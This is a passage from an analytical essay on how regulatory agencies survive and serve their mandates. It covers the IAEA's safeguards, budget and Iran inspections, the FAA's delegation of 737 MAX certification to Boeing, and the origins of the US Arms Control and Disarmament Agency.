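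The agency's promotional work gives states that care little about nuclear proliferation a reason to pay dues, attend meetings and vote. Their votes can also restrain inspections, since developing states have often resisted spending more on safeguards unless technical cooperation grew too. The promotional work does not explain why states admit inspectors, because the NPT obliges them to do so whether or not they belong to the agency.

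### How failure in Iraq led to new powers

Iraq belonged to the NPT, and inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, where they found the accounts in order. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave the agency exceptional powers to search the country. Its inspectors found a weapons programme that had cost billions of dollars and employed thousands of people. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that the inspectors had no routine right to enter.

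This was the worst failure in the agency's history, but the agency came out of it stronger. Governments could blame the narrow rules they had written, and they had no other body to send. Hans Blix, the Swedish director general, told them that inspectors needed more information, access to more places and firm support from the Security Council.

The Board began with powers that the agency arguably already had. In 1992 it confirmed that the agency could request a special inspection at a site that a state had not declared. It also asked states to submit plans for a new nuclear plant as soon as they decided to build it. The old practice had let them wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. From 1993 the secretariat worked out a longer list of reforms. It could adopt some of them at once, such as swabbing inside declared plants for traces of enrichment. The others needed new legal consent,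 and the Board put these into the Model Additional Protocol, which it approved in May 1997.

A state that accepts the Protocol makes a much wider declaration. It must describe its uranium mines, its research on the nuclear fuel cycle even where no nuclear material is involved, every building on a nuclear site, the factories that make parts such as centrifuges, and its exports of specialised equipment. Inspectors compare this with satellite images, trade records and intelligence from other governments. If they find a discrepancy, they can visit the location, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice for a building on a site where they are already working. They can also take swabs, which can reveal microscopic particles of enriched uranium. If the evidence is consistent, the agency concludes that all the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use, and it can cut back routine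 inspections.

Under the old system, inspectors mainly checked whether any declared material was missing, while the Protocol lets them check whether a state has material it never declared. But the Protocol binds only states that accept it. More than 140 have, while Brazil and Egypt have long declined. Iran signed in 2003, applied the Protocol without ratifying it, and has stopped twice, most recently in 2021.

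The Iraqi case complicates the finding by Carpenter and Lewis that politicians learn from disasters which agencies to close. A disaster can strengthen an agency when the people judging it believe it lacked power and closing it would leave nobody to do the work. Chernobyl also strengthened the agency. Within months of the 1986 accident, governments signed two conventions that gave it duties in nuclear emergencies.

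### The budget

Safeguards take the largest share of the IAEA's €436.1 million operating budget for 2026, according to *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025). In 1970 they took about a tenth of a far smaller budget.

| Programme | 2026 operating budget (€ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear verification (safeguards) | 171.4 | 39% |
| Policy, management and administration | 94.6 | 22% |
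| Nuclear techniques for development and the environment | 48.5 | 11% |
| Nuclear power, fuel cycle and science | 47.7 | 11% |
| Nuclear safety and security | 42.8 | 10% |
| Management of technical cooperation | 31.1 | 7% |

These figures leave out €129.1 million for technical cooperation projects. Adding that money brings the three promotional programmes to about €256 million, one and a half times the amount for safeguards.

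The budget has barely grown in real terms for most of the past forty years. The big Western contributors have coordinated their positions through the Geneva Group since the 1960s, according to *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026) in the Australian policy journal Pearls and Irritations. In the 1980s the group began to insist on "zero real growth", which allowed budgets to rise only with inflation, and later on "zero nominal growth", which allowed no rise at all. In 2012 the agency had a regular budget of €331.5 million and more than 2,300 staff, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA cash gap may hinder nuke role, report says*. It had about 2,550 staff in 2022, and its 2026 budget is €442.1 million including capital spending. The budget rose by a third from 2012 to 2026, roughly as much as consumer prices in the euro area, while 20 more states joined the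 agency in the decade to 2025 and the amount of nuclear material under safeguards reached a record.

For 2026 and 2027, the secretariat asked for zero real growth in its budget, but the members granted zero nominal growth, which cut €51 million from the plan over the two years. Niskanen's theory predicts a very different outcome for a monopoly supplier whose officials know far more about the work than its sponsors do. The agency's history looks more like Miller and Moe's version, in which the sponsors conceal their position and decide last.

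Voluntary money fills part of the gap. The agency's plan for 2026 puts total resources at €759 million, but that includes €187.6 million of work for which it still has to find donors. In *What Price Nuclear Governance*, the scholar Trevor Findlay judged the agency's funding too small for its core functions and its growing reliance on voluntary money a problem. Donors can choose what they pay for and attach conditions. In 2008 the director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told members that such money funded 90 percent of the nuclear security programme, which helps states protect nuclear material from terrorists, and 30 percent of nuclear safety, according to UN News' *Short of funds and resources, UN nuclear agency at crossroads, warns chief* (2008). When Iran agreed to extra inspections, the Board had to call a special session to find emergency money, according to World Politics Review's *Responsible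 for Verifying Iran Nuclear Deal, IAEA Lacks Reliable Support*.

The United States pays about a quarter of the agency's regular budget and is also a leading voluntary donor. Congress has treated the agency unusually well. The Christian Science Monitor's *Nuclear watchdog short of cash* (2007) cites a State Department official who said that a new US law capped contributions to international organisations at 22 percent of their budgets and exempted only the IAEA. President Barack Obama later pushed to double the agency's budget, Inter Press Service reported, but the members never agreed. Even the second Trump administration initially planned to pay all of the $33 million it owed the IAEA in a 2025 spending plan that set aside nothing towards the roughly $270 million it still owed the UN's regular budget for the year. The plan also covered in full what the US owed NATO, the World Trade Organization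 and a few other bodies.

Payments to the agency have since become less reliable. The United States and China are together responsible for about 45 percent of the regular budget, and Pearls and Irritations describes both as increasingly late. About €124 million of the 2025 assessment, nearly a third, was still unpaid when the EU complained of an unprecedented increase in arrears. In June 2026 Director General Rafael Grossi warned that the agency could not meet its legal obligations without large payments soon. In October Andrea Stricker (2026), in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies*, wrote that Washington was holding back money from two leading non-proliferation agencies that the State Department had described as serving American security. A member loses its vote only when it falls more than two years behind, so a large contributor can put financial pressure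 on the agency for a long time without penalty.

Governments have shown that they want the agency to exist, but they keep it short of money. In May, the EU (2026) told the budget committee that repeated zero nominal growth amounted to real cuts and could not continue without harming the agency's work, but then supported the budget for the sake of consensus.

### Whose interests the secretariat serves

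The political scientists Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore argued in *Rules for the World* (2004) that international organisations are bureaucracies with power of their own. Their staff have expertise that governments lack, and they use it to define problems, often in ways that call for more of what the organisation already does. Barnett and Finnemore worked mainly from the International Monetary Fund, the UN refugee agency and UN peacekeeping, so their argument applies to the IAEA only by analogy.

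ElBaradei's 2008 speech fits the analogy well. He complained of "a disconnect" between what members asked for and "the legal authority and resources available to us". A bureau head who wanted to expand would make the same complaint, and so would an honest inspector whose budget could not cover his duties.

In *Nuclear Authority* (2015), the political scientist Robert Brown argues that states came to defer to the agency's judgements because it offered neutral technical expertise that they needed and could not easily produce themselves. In his account, this gave the agency some power over the states that had created it to help them cooperate. On this view, the staff can best gain influence by being right and looking impartial, which is close to Carpenter's account of reputation in American agencies.

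Before the Iraq war, the agency contradicted the United States, its largest contributor, which a secretariat concerned only with next year's budget would have avoided doing. In March 2003, as the United States prepared to invade on the claim that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme, ElBaradei told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of this and that documents about Iraqi purchases of uranium from Niger were not authentic. The invaders found no such programme. In 2005 the United States tried and failed to stop ElBaradei's appointment to a third term, and that autumn he and the agency shared the Nobel Peace Prize.

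Leaders can also have ambitions beyond the agency. Grossi is a candidate for UN secretary-general, and came second in a November 2026 straw poll of the Security Council, with nine votes to encourage him and four to discourage. Al Jazeera's *Rafael Grossi is eyeing the UN’s top job* (2026) reports that observers see his programme as favourable to President Trump, and that he faces accusations of partisanship, especially from Iran. Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto a candidate, so Grossi has a personal stake in how those governments see his handling of Iran. This does not make his reports wrong, but the suspicion of bias harms an agency that depends on its reputation for neutrality.

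### North Korea and Iran

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not accept safeguards until 1992. It declared that it had separated plutonium from spent fuel only once, but within months inspectors had samples whose chemical analysis pointed to several occasions. In February 1993 the agency called for a special inspection of two suspected waste sites, using the power that the Board had reaffirmed after Iraq. North Korea refused and gave notice that it would leave the treaty. The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which did little more than urge it to cooperate.

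North Korea left the agency in 1994, but a deal with Washington that year kept inspectors at its main nuclear site to monitor a freeze. It expelled them in December 2002, announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003 and tested its first bomb in 2006. Inspectors returned in 2007 and had to leave again in 2009. The agency has since followed the programme largely through satellite images. Its safeguards had worked as a warning, but governments could not agree on how to respond.

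Iran shows how quickly the agency can lose even its ability to raise the alarm. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked the next day, the United States joined in, and the agency's inspectors left the country. By November they had returned to many of the sites that had not been attacked, according to the director general's statement to the Board (2025). The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026. That September the director general, Rafael Grossi, told the agency's General Conference that he had had to withdraw his inspectors and that they had verified nothing on the ground for more than six months, apart from one visit to the Bushehr power plant in June, as Anadolu reported in *UAEA Başkanı Grossi, küresel nükleer silahlanmaya karşı uyarıda bulundu*.

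In June, Euronews' *IAEA chief says inspections of Iran's nuclear sites 'going to happen'* (2026) reported the agency chief's assurance that inspectors would get in, but by November they had not. They did visit Bushehr again in September, though that plant runs on low-enriched Russian fuel. The main worry is Iran's unverified stock of enriched uranium. The agency's last figure is 440.9 kilograms enriched up to 60 percent, which contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten times the 25-kilogram threshold. Inspectors should normally check such material every month, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Iran also announced an enrichment plant at Isfahan shortly before the 2025 attacks. Inspectors were due to see it on the day the bombing began, and the agency still does not know exactly where it is.

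The United States, Britain, France and Germany told the Board on 19 November 2026 that there was no technical obstacle to inspection and that Iran was stonewalling (Francois Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect, according to Iranian state television (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). Iran has told the agency that it cannot discuss monitoring while the American president threatens its nuclear sites, and that it is firmly committed to resuming safeguards once conditions allow. Of the four countries, the United States is in an awkward position because it took part in the bombing that ended the inspections it now wants resumed.

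On paper, little has changed. Iran remains a member of the agency and a party to the NPT, and its safeguards agreement is still in force. Najafi spoke at the General Conference in September even though UN sanctions kept the head of Iran's nuclear organisation from attending, as Al Jazeera's *US blocks Iran nuclear chief from attending IAEA conference in Vienna* (2026) reported. The system still runs elsewhere, and about 800 inspectors carry out almost 3,000 field verifications a year. A table of agency survival like Debre and Dijkstra's would correctly record the IAEA as a success as an organisation. But the staff's stake in the rule could not get inspectors access in Iran, because access depends on the consent of the state under inspection and on what other governments will do if it refuses.

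### Does the wider mission help or distract?

Critics of the agency's breadth can argue that it has collected tasks as an official would who wanted to keep the organisation alive. Its current flagship programmes include cancer care, food security, plastic pollution and diseases that pass from animals to people. Over 72 percent of the projects in its operating budget are labelled as linked to the UN's development goals. After the attacks of September 2001, it created a voluntary fund for nuclear security. Its tasks can also compete for staff and money. Findlay's *Sustaining the Nuclear Watchdog* recounts that during the Fukushima accident of 2011, the agency moved about 200 people from their normal work and used up all the uncommitted money in its safety and security budget.

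A more serious complaint is that the agency's promotion of nuclear technology can contribute to the weapons programmes its safeguards are meant to detect. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2009 that Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria, all then on the US list of state sponsors of terrorism, had together received more than $55 million in technical cooperation between 1997 and 2007. Most such projects have nothing to do with weapons. But a 2014 statistical study by Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found that states receiving help related to the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to pursue a bomb. States already interested in weapons may be more likely to ask for that help, so the link does not prove that the help caused the weapons programmes.

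Defenders reply that the wider mission sustains the narrow one. Its contribution is mostly political rather than financial, since rich states pay most of the bill for safeguards and value the agency chiefly for its work on security. The wider mission gives more than a hundred governments with little stake in verification a reason to support an organisation whose inspectors they might otherwise see as agents of the great powers.

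The IAEA's safety role also gives its staff useful work when inspectors cannot get in. When the war in Iran began in 2026, Grossi told a special session of the Board that the agency had immediately turned to possible radiological emergencies and that its emergency centre was already monitoring radiation levels in the region (IAEA, 2026). Agency staff have lived at the Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia power plant in Ukraine since 2022, and the agency has published over 360 reports on conditions there. This work cannot locate Iran's uranium, but it keeps experts employed, governments in the habit of contacting the agency, and a technical staff ready to return.

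It is harder to settle how much of this breadth the agency needs. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague has inspected chemical plants since 1997 with a far smaller development programme, and nearly every state belongs to it. The body preparing to enforce the nuclear test ban has existed since 1996 and has an even narrower task. But neither has had to persuade poor countries to give up a technology that rich ones were advertising as the future of electricity, a problem the negotiators of the IAEA's Statute faced in 1956. The case for the dual mandate is therefore strongest for the agency's first decades, when it had to win members. The case for adding plastic pollution to the mandate in the 2020s is much weaker, particularly in years when the safeguards budget shrinks in real terms.

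## The Federal Aviation Administration

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates US civil aviation and runs the country's air traffic control. It can refuse to approve an aircraft, limit a factory's output or ground an entire fleet on its own authority, whereas IAEA inspectors need a state's consent to enter its plants. The agency dates from 1958, and the rule that new airliner designs need government approval is about thirty years older. Neither has ever been close to repeal. Yet in 2017 the FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX, and two of them crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people.

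### The duty to promote

In June 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. Several bodies shared responsibility for air safety at the time, and Congress merged much of their work into a new agency with a dual mandate through the Federal Aviation Act of 1958. Flying's *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA's Original 'Dual Mandate'?* explains that the FAA had to regulate air commerce to promote "its development and safety", and also to promote civil aeronautics in general.

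These duties are usually compatible, because people avoid flying when they think it is unsafe, but they conflict when a safety measure is expensive. After a fire in an airliner's cargo hold in 1988, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, asked the FAA to require smoke detectors and fire suppression in holds of that type. The FAA declined because of the cost. On 11 May 1996 a fire broke out in such a hold on ValuJet Flight 592, and the aircraft crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. Critics blamed the dual mandate. The background of the FAA's administrator, David Hinson, added to the FAA's difficulties. According to a history by the FAA, he had been executive vice president for marketing and business development at Douglas Aircraft, which built the crashed DC-9.

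That October Congress passed a law with a section titled "Elimination of dual mandate". The section made safety the highest priority and replaced the duty to promote civil aeronautics with a duty to encourage it. In the conference report, Congress said it did not intend to change the FAA's organisation or functions, and wanted to deal with a public perception of conflict. Under the U.S. Code, the administrator must still promote the efficiency of air travel around the world as well as its safety. The FAA kept its staff, sources of money and daily contact with the industry, so the 1996 law is a poor test of whether ending a dual mandate makes a regulator stricter.

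### Which staff Congress would miss

Most of the FAA's money comes from the Airport and Airway Trust Fund, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Civil Aviation Programs* (2025). Congress created the fund in 1970 and finances it with taxes on tickets, freight and fuel. The fund takes in more when more people fly, so the agency benefits from growth in air travel whatever its statute tells it to encourage. Congress still decides each year how much the FAA may spend. The FAA doesn't charge manufacturers for certifying their aircraft, whereas the European regulator does.

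Most of the agency's work is air traffic control rather than safety certification. Congress gave the FAA $12.7 billion for operations in the 2024 fiscal year, with $9.4 billion (74 percent) going to air traffic control and $1.7 billion (14 percent) to the aviation safety office. That office had about 7,100 staff in 2020, most of whom oversaw airlines, repair shops and pilots. Its Aircraft Certification Service, which checks new designs, had about 1,300.

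In the spring of 2013, Congress showed that it would miss the FAA's air traffic controllers. Automatic budget cuts forced the agency to put its employees on unpaid leave, and from 21 April a shortage of controllers delayed flights across the country. Within six days both chambers had voted to let the FAA move up to $253 million from airport grants to end the leave. Passengers, airlines and travelling legislators all notice when controllers are away, but only a manufacturer notices when a certification engineer is away, and its obvious remedy is to ask the FAA to let it do more of the checking itself.

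The engineers tried to defend their work through their unions. In February 2017 the National Air Traffic Controllers Association and two other unions sent the FAA *Aircraft Certification "Transformation"* (2017), a dissent from a planned reorganisation. They objected that the plan would cut engineers' involvement in overseeing certification by 60 percent. They argued that audits carried out months or years after approval would probably miss unsafe features, and that management's claims about a lack of resources were inaccurate. The FAA went ahead with the reorganisation that July.

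Here a bureaucratic constituency behaved as the theory predicts but lost to its own managers. Dunleavy's idea that senior officials shed routine work fits the episode better than Niskanen's idea that bureaucrats maximise their budgets.

### How a manufacturer's employees act for the FAA

To sell a new airliner, a manufacturer must show that the design meets the FAA's rules. It first agrees with the agency on a certification plan that lists the applicable rules and the tests or analyses that will show compliance. An FAA engineer or a delegate acting for the FAA must then review each piece of evidence and formally find that the design complies. Once all the findings are made, the FAA reviews the delegates' work and issues a type certificate for the design. Each finished aircraft also needs its own airworthiness certificate before delivery.

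The FAA has delegated work for more than fifty years, and regulators in other countries also delegate. Federal rules in Title 14 Part 183 cover both doctors who examine pilots and engineers who check aircraft parts. Under the older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers, who usually worked for the manufacturer but dealt directly with an FAA contact. In 2005 the agency created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme, which authorizes companies instead. Boeing received its authorization in 2009.

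The fullest public account of how this worked is the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. Boeing appointed, paid and supervised about 1,500 representatives who were supposed to act for the FAA. The FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers, which left more than 60 representatives per engineer. Boeing's managers also acted as intermediaries between the representatives and the FAA's specialists, partly to spare the specialists too many inquiries.

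A representative with a concern therefore normally raised it inside Boeing, where colleagues could explain it away. When an FAA engineer objected to a design, Boeing could appeal to the engineer's superiors. One FAA employee complained in a survey that companies "just keep going up the chain until they get the answers they want". The FAA can remove a delegate for poor work but rarely does. In one case under the older system, the FAA had concerns about an engineer in 1997 but did not end his appointment until January 2001.

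The system also lets the FAA punish a company that pressures its representatives. In 2015 Boeing settled 13 cases and investigations, some involving representatives who had pressed the company's interests. It paid $12 million and risked another $24 million if it broke the agreement. Its gross profits were more than $80 billion over the period when most of the violations occurred. Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* describes a later $1.21 million settlement of two more cases involving undue pressure on representatives.

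### The 737 MAX

Boeing developed the MAX to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus, the A320neo. It put larger engines on the 737, which the FAA had first approved in 1967, and asked the FAA to certify the result as a new version of an old aircraft. That meant less scrutiny and, if the changes seemed small enough, no expensive simulator training for pilots. But the new engines made the aircraft handle differently in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down when the aircraft seemed to be climbing at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two sensors to measure this angle, and MCAS relied on one at a time.

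The House committee found several points at which the FAA could have learned of the danger. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, a delay he considered catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. In 2013 Boeing staff decided to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring more certification work and training, and a representative acting for the FAA agreed. In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power at low speed. Within hours Boeing asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the officials who agreed did not know about the change.

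In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing (32 percent). By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91 (87 percent). It approved the aircraft in March 2017.

On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on Lion Air Flight 610 from Jakarta. The software pushed the nose down more than 20 times as the pilots tried to raise it, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA told airlines how to handle such a failure but did not ground the MAX. Its analysis that December estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. On 10 March 2019 the same fault brought down Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the aircraft before the FAA did on 13 March. The FAA did not let the MAX fly passengers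 again until November 2020.

The House committee found that multiple Boeing representatives knew about the ten-second test, but it found no evidence that any of them had told the FAA. No rule specifically required them to. In February 2021, the Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, but that the process had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS and that Boeing's representatives were not independent enough. The same audit found that some engineers could approve designs they had worked on, according to *FAA again under fire over MAX certification process* (Dowling, 2021). Two of the inspector general's 14 recommendations remain open, including one to update the rule on changes to older aircraft. The certification rule had therefore survived, and the FAA and Boeing had followed it, but it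 had not kept a dangerous aircraft out of service.

### Boeing loses powers and gets them back

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The Act required the FAA to approve each new representative at the manufacturers of large airliners from 2022, and barred the agency from delegating findings on critical systems until it had checked the company's assumptions about how pilots would react. It also raised the penalties for interfering with representatives.

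It also barred the FAA, after two years, from certifying any airliner without a modern system for alerting pilots to faults, which the 737 lacked. Two versions of the MAX were still awaiting approval as the deadline approached, and Boeing lobbied for relief. Congress exempted them in December 2022, on condition that MAX aircraft receive other cockpit improvements. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the FAA certified the second version in October 2026 and that this approval triggered those requirements across the fleet.

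The Act also required an outside panel to review companies with delegated authority. The panel's report, FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes* (2024), found that Boeing's new structure gave managers fewer chances to retaliate against representatives, but that they could still do so through salaries and furlough rankings. The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations in *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

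By then a manufacturing error at Boeing had caused another crisis. On 5 January 2024 a panel filling an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. Factory workers had removed the panel and refitted it without the four bolts meant to hold it in place. The NTSB blamed Boeing's poor training and supervision, and found that weak FAA surveillance had contributed. The FAA responded much more firmly than it had after the Lion Air crash, grounding similar aircraft within a day and then capping production.

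| Date | FAA decision |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Takes over the issuing of airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX |
| 2022 | Does the same for the 787 because of production faults |
| January 2024 | Caps MAX production at 38 a month |
| May 2025 | Renews Boeing's delegated authority for three years |
| September 2025 | Lets Boeing issue some airworthiness certificates again, in alternate weeks |
| October 2025 | Raises the production cap to 42 a month |
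| July 2026 | Lets Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for all MAX and 787 aircraft |

The cap limited Boeing less than it appeared to. Value The Markets' *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets for flight* reports that investigations and a strike kept production well below 38 for most of 2024, and that Boeing reached the limit only in the second quarter of 2025. It also reports that the FAA proposed $3.1 million in fines over violations that included the blowout.

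In October 2024 the FAA still had no criteria for deciding when to return authority to Boeing. In September 2025 it announced that its inspectors and Boeing's representatives would do the final check on finished aircraft in alternate weeks (FAA, 2025). After eight months, the FAA (2026) reported that the two groups had made comparable findings about quality, and it returned the work to Boeing. This is better evidence than an assurance from Boeing, though the representatives knew that the FAA would compare their weeks with its own. The FAA has kept a firmer hold on design. It took almost a decade to approve the MAX 7, and the FAA (2026) says its staff performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls and other critical systems. Boeing also had to pass an FAA audit before it could deliver aircraft from a new production line, as Johnsson and Ostrower (2026) reported in November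 in *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*.

### Capture, or too few engineers

The House committee attributed the FAA's weak oversight of Boeing to "regulatory capture". One party's staff wrote its report, but Senate Commerce Committee investigators under a Republican chairman reached some similar conclusions. They found that Boeing had improperly influenced simulator tests of pilots' reactions while the FAA was deciding whether the MAX could fly again, and that senior FAA leaders might have obstructed the inspector general.

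A less sinister explanation is that the FAA had too few people who understood what Boeing was doing. In 2015 the Transportation Department's inspector general found, in *FAA Lacks an Effective Staffing Model and Risk-Based Oversight Process*, that the agency had no comprehensive way to work out how many staff it needed to oversee companies with delegated authority. In May 2025 the GAO, Congress's audit office, was still urging the FAA to deal with skill gaps in its workforce. In 2020 the Special Committee to Review the Federal Aviation Administration's Aircraft Certification Process, which the transportation secretary appointed after the crashes, defended delegation as effective and recommended improving it.

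A survey of the FAA's safety staff in the winter of 2019–20 supports both explanations. Of those who replied, 52 percent did not think the office had enough resources and staff for safety. In the certification service, 56 percent thought outside pressure got in the way of safety decisions. Only a quarter of the 7,147 employees replied, and unhappy ones may have been more likely to, although 71 percent of respondents said their immediate manager supported safety. Boeing's 2016 survey of its representatives found that 39 percent had perceived undue pressure and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

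A staff shortage would lead FAA officials to miss problems, while industry capture would lead them to see problems and give way. The MCAS case mostly fits the shortage explanation. Many of the people who needed to know about the 2016 redesign never heard of it, partly because FAA test pilots who knew about it did not tell other offices.

In other cases, the FAA's specialists warned that debris from a failing engine could cut the MAX's rudder cable and objected to weaker lightning protection on the 787. Managers overruled them both times and sided with Boeing. Hiring more engineers would not have changed those decisions. The delay in grounding the MAX is harder to classify, since officials knew the risk but may honestly have expected pilots to cope until Boeing corrected the software.

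The shortage also had political causes. In 2012 Congress told the FAA to work with industry on its certification process. Ali Bahrami of the FAA and a Boeing manager who worked on the company's delegated authority chaired the committee that drew up the recommendations. The FAA then expanded delegation. Bahrami left in 2013 for the manufacturers' trade association and returned in 2017 to run the FAA's aviation safety office. One FAA employee compared meetings with Boeing to "a knife fight with Nerf weapons". Delegation can grow without bribery or bad faith, because engineers who stop checking designs lose the skill to check them, and each increase makes the next one look more necessary.

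### What else keeps flying safe

Flying in the United States nevertheless became very safe. From 2010 to 2018, US airlines operated more than ten million flights a year and lost one passenger in an accident. By the FAA's count, deaths per 100 million passengers had fallen by 95 percent in twenty years. Those figures leave out the 346 people who died in two crashes of an aircraft model the FAA had certified, because both happened abroad on foreign airlines.

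The FAA's close relationship with industry weakened certification, but it also contributed to this record. The 1996 law that ended the dual mandate protected safety information that companies volunteered. From the late 1990s the FAA, airlines, manufacturers and unions studied accident data together and agreed on remedies, many of which airlines adopted before any rule required them. An airline can share its mistakes with the regulator without losing many sales, whereas a manufacturer that reveals a design flaw may have to delay an aircraft program worth billions.

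Several outside constituencies defend safety even when the FAA is slow. Pilots' own lives are at risk, and their unions have the expertise to argue with Boeing. After the MAX crashes, Daniel Carey, whose union represented 15,000 American Airlines pilots, told Congress it was presumptuous to claim that American-trained crews would have survived. Insurers pay for wrecked aircraft and passengers' claims, so they have a reason to charge careless airlines more, although their influence on aircraft design is hard to trace. Boeing lost roughly $20 billion from the MAX grounding, far more than any FAA fine.

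Foreign regulators have more direct power, since Boeing sells much of its output abroad. They had long accepted most of the FAA's findings without repeating the work. When they stopped trusting those findings in March 2019, the FAA's certificate became much less valuable to Boeing. Even Boeing therefore has a reason to want a regulator that other governments respect.

The NTSB does not approve aircraft, so it lacks the FAA's incentive to defend past approvals. Congress made it fully independent of the Department of Transportation in 1974 so that it could criticise the department's agencies. It has only a few hundred staff and cannot issue rules, so its standing depends on explaining accidents correctly, including those in which the FAA was at fault. AVweb's *FAA Doesn't Do Most Aircraft Certification Work* recounts how the NTSB criticised the FAA's guidance and oversight after battery fires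 on the 787. However, President Trump dismissed the NTSB's vice-chairman, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, although its board members serve fixed terms.

The NTSB usually acts after people have died. On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter hit an airliner landing at Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. It was the country's worst air disaster since 2001. The fault lay in air traffic control, the part of the FAA with the most money and the strongest constituency. Under the FAA's *Order 1100.1D* (2024), a separate FAA office is supposed to oversee air traffic control, but both answer to the same administrator. NTSB investigators found that the FAA's own data recorded more than 15,000 occasions in just over three years when helicopters and airliners came close to each other near the airport. The FAA closed the helicopter route beside the runway after the collision.

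## Nuclear arms control in Washington: an agency abolished and laboratories paid to adapt

Congress created the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) in 1961 to make the case for arms control inside the government, so its staff had to argue with far larger departments, whereas the FAA's certification engineers lost an argument with their own managers. ACDA's staff helped negotiate most of the major nuclear treaties, but in 1997 President Bill Clinton agreed to close the agency to get a Senate vote on a treaty banning chemical weapons. In the 1990s his administration also maintained a halt on nuclear explosive testing, partly by paying the weapons laboratories, which had wanted the tests, to do other work. The weapons complex now receives nearly three times as much money as it did in 1995, after inflation, and the United States has not set off a nuclear explosion since September 1992.

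### An agency built to disagree

President John F. Kennedy's advisers did not want to leave arms control to an existing department. The State Department mainly works to keep good relations with other countries, which is harder when its diplomats also accuse them of cheating on treaties. The Pentagon seeks security by building weapons. John McCloy, who sponsored the bill to create the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) for Kennedy, told the Senate in effect that the subject was too important to be "buried in the State Department", according to *A Return to Arms Control and Non-Proliferation Process* (Graham 2008). Thomas Graham was a senior ACDA official for many years.

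The law made the agency's director the president's principal adviser on arms control. The director worked under the secretary of state but could take disagreements to the president. In its first twelve years the agency never had more than 270 staff or a budget above $10 million.

The founders also tried to win over people who might have attacked the agency. Robert Lovett, a former defence secretary, had warned Congress that it could turn into "a sort of bureau of beatniks". Michael Krepon's *ACDA* recounts that Lovett then became a founding member of its advisory committee. The first two directors, William Foster and Gerard Smith, were Republicans with long records in government.

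The agency's greatest success came early, with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which IAEA inspectors still enforce. The State Department had wanted to share control of a nuclear force with NATO allies, while ACDA pressed for a treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. President Lyndon Johnson sided with ACDA. Graham thinks the treaty might never have existed without an independent agency. He is not a neutral witness, but the State Department's opposition makes his claim plausible.

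Few people outside Washington made a living from the agency, since it ran no factories, licensed no firms and employed almost nobody in senators' home states. Its main defenders were scientists, former officials and a few legislators on the committees that had created it.

### Senator Jackson's objection

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks agreements, known as SALT I. One was the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited missile defences, and the other froze the number of missile launchers for five years. Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington State, thought the freeze favoured the Soviet Union and blamed the negotiators, including Smith.

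According to Luther Carter's *Arms Control Agency* (1973), a news report in *Science*, Jackson was openly convinced that ACDA had a selfish bureaucratic interest in reaching agreements and should not lead negotiations. Giving officials a stake in a rule lets its opponents discount whatever those officials say in its favour.

Jackson also got a seat at the talks for his own side. General Edward Rowny said in an oral history published by the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers that Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, had wanted Jackson's vote for the ABM Treaty and in return let him name the military's representative at the next round of talks. Jackson chose Rowny, who stayed for six years, then resigned in 1979 and campaigned against the treaty that the talks had produced.

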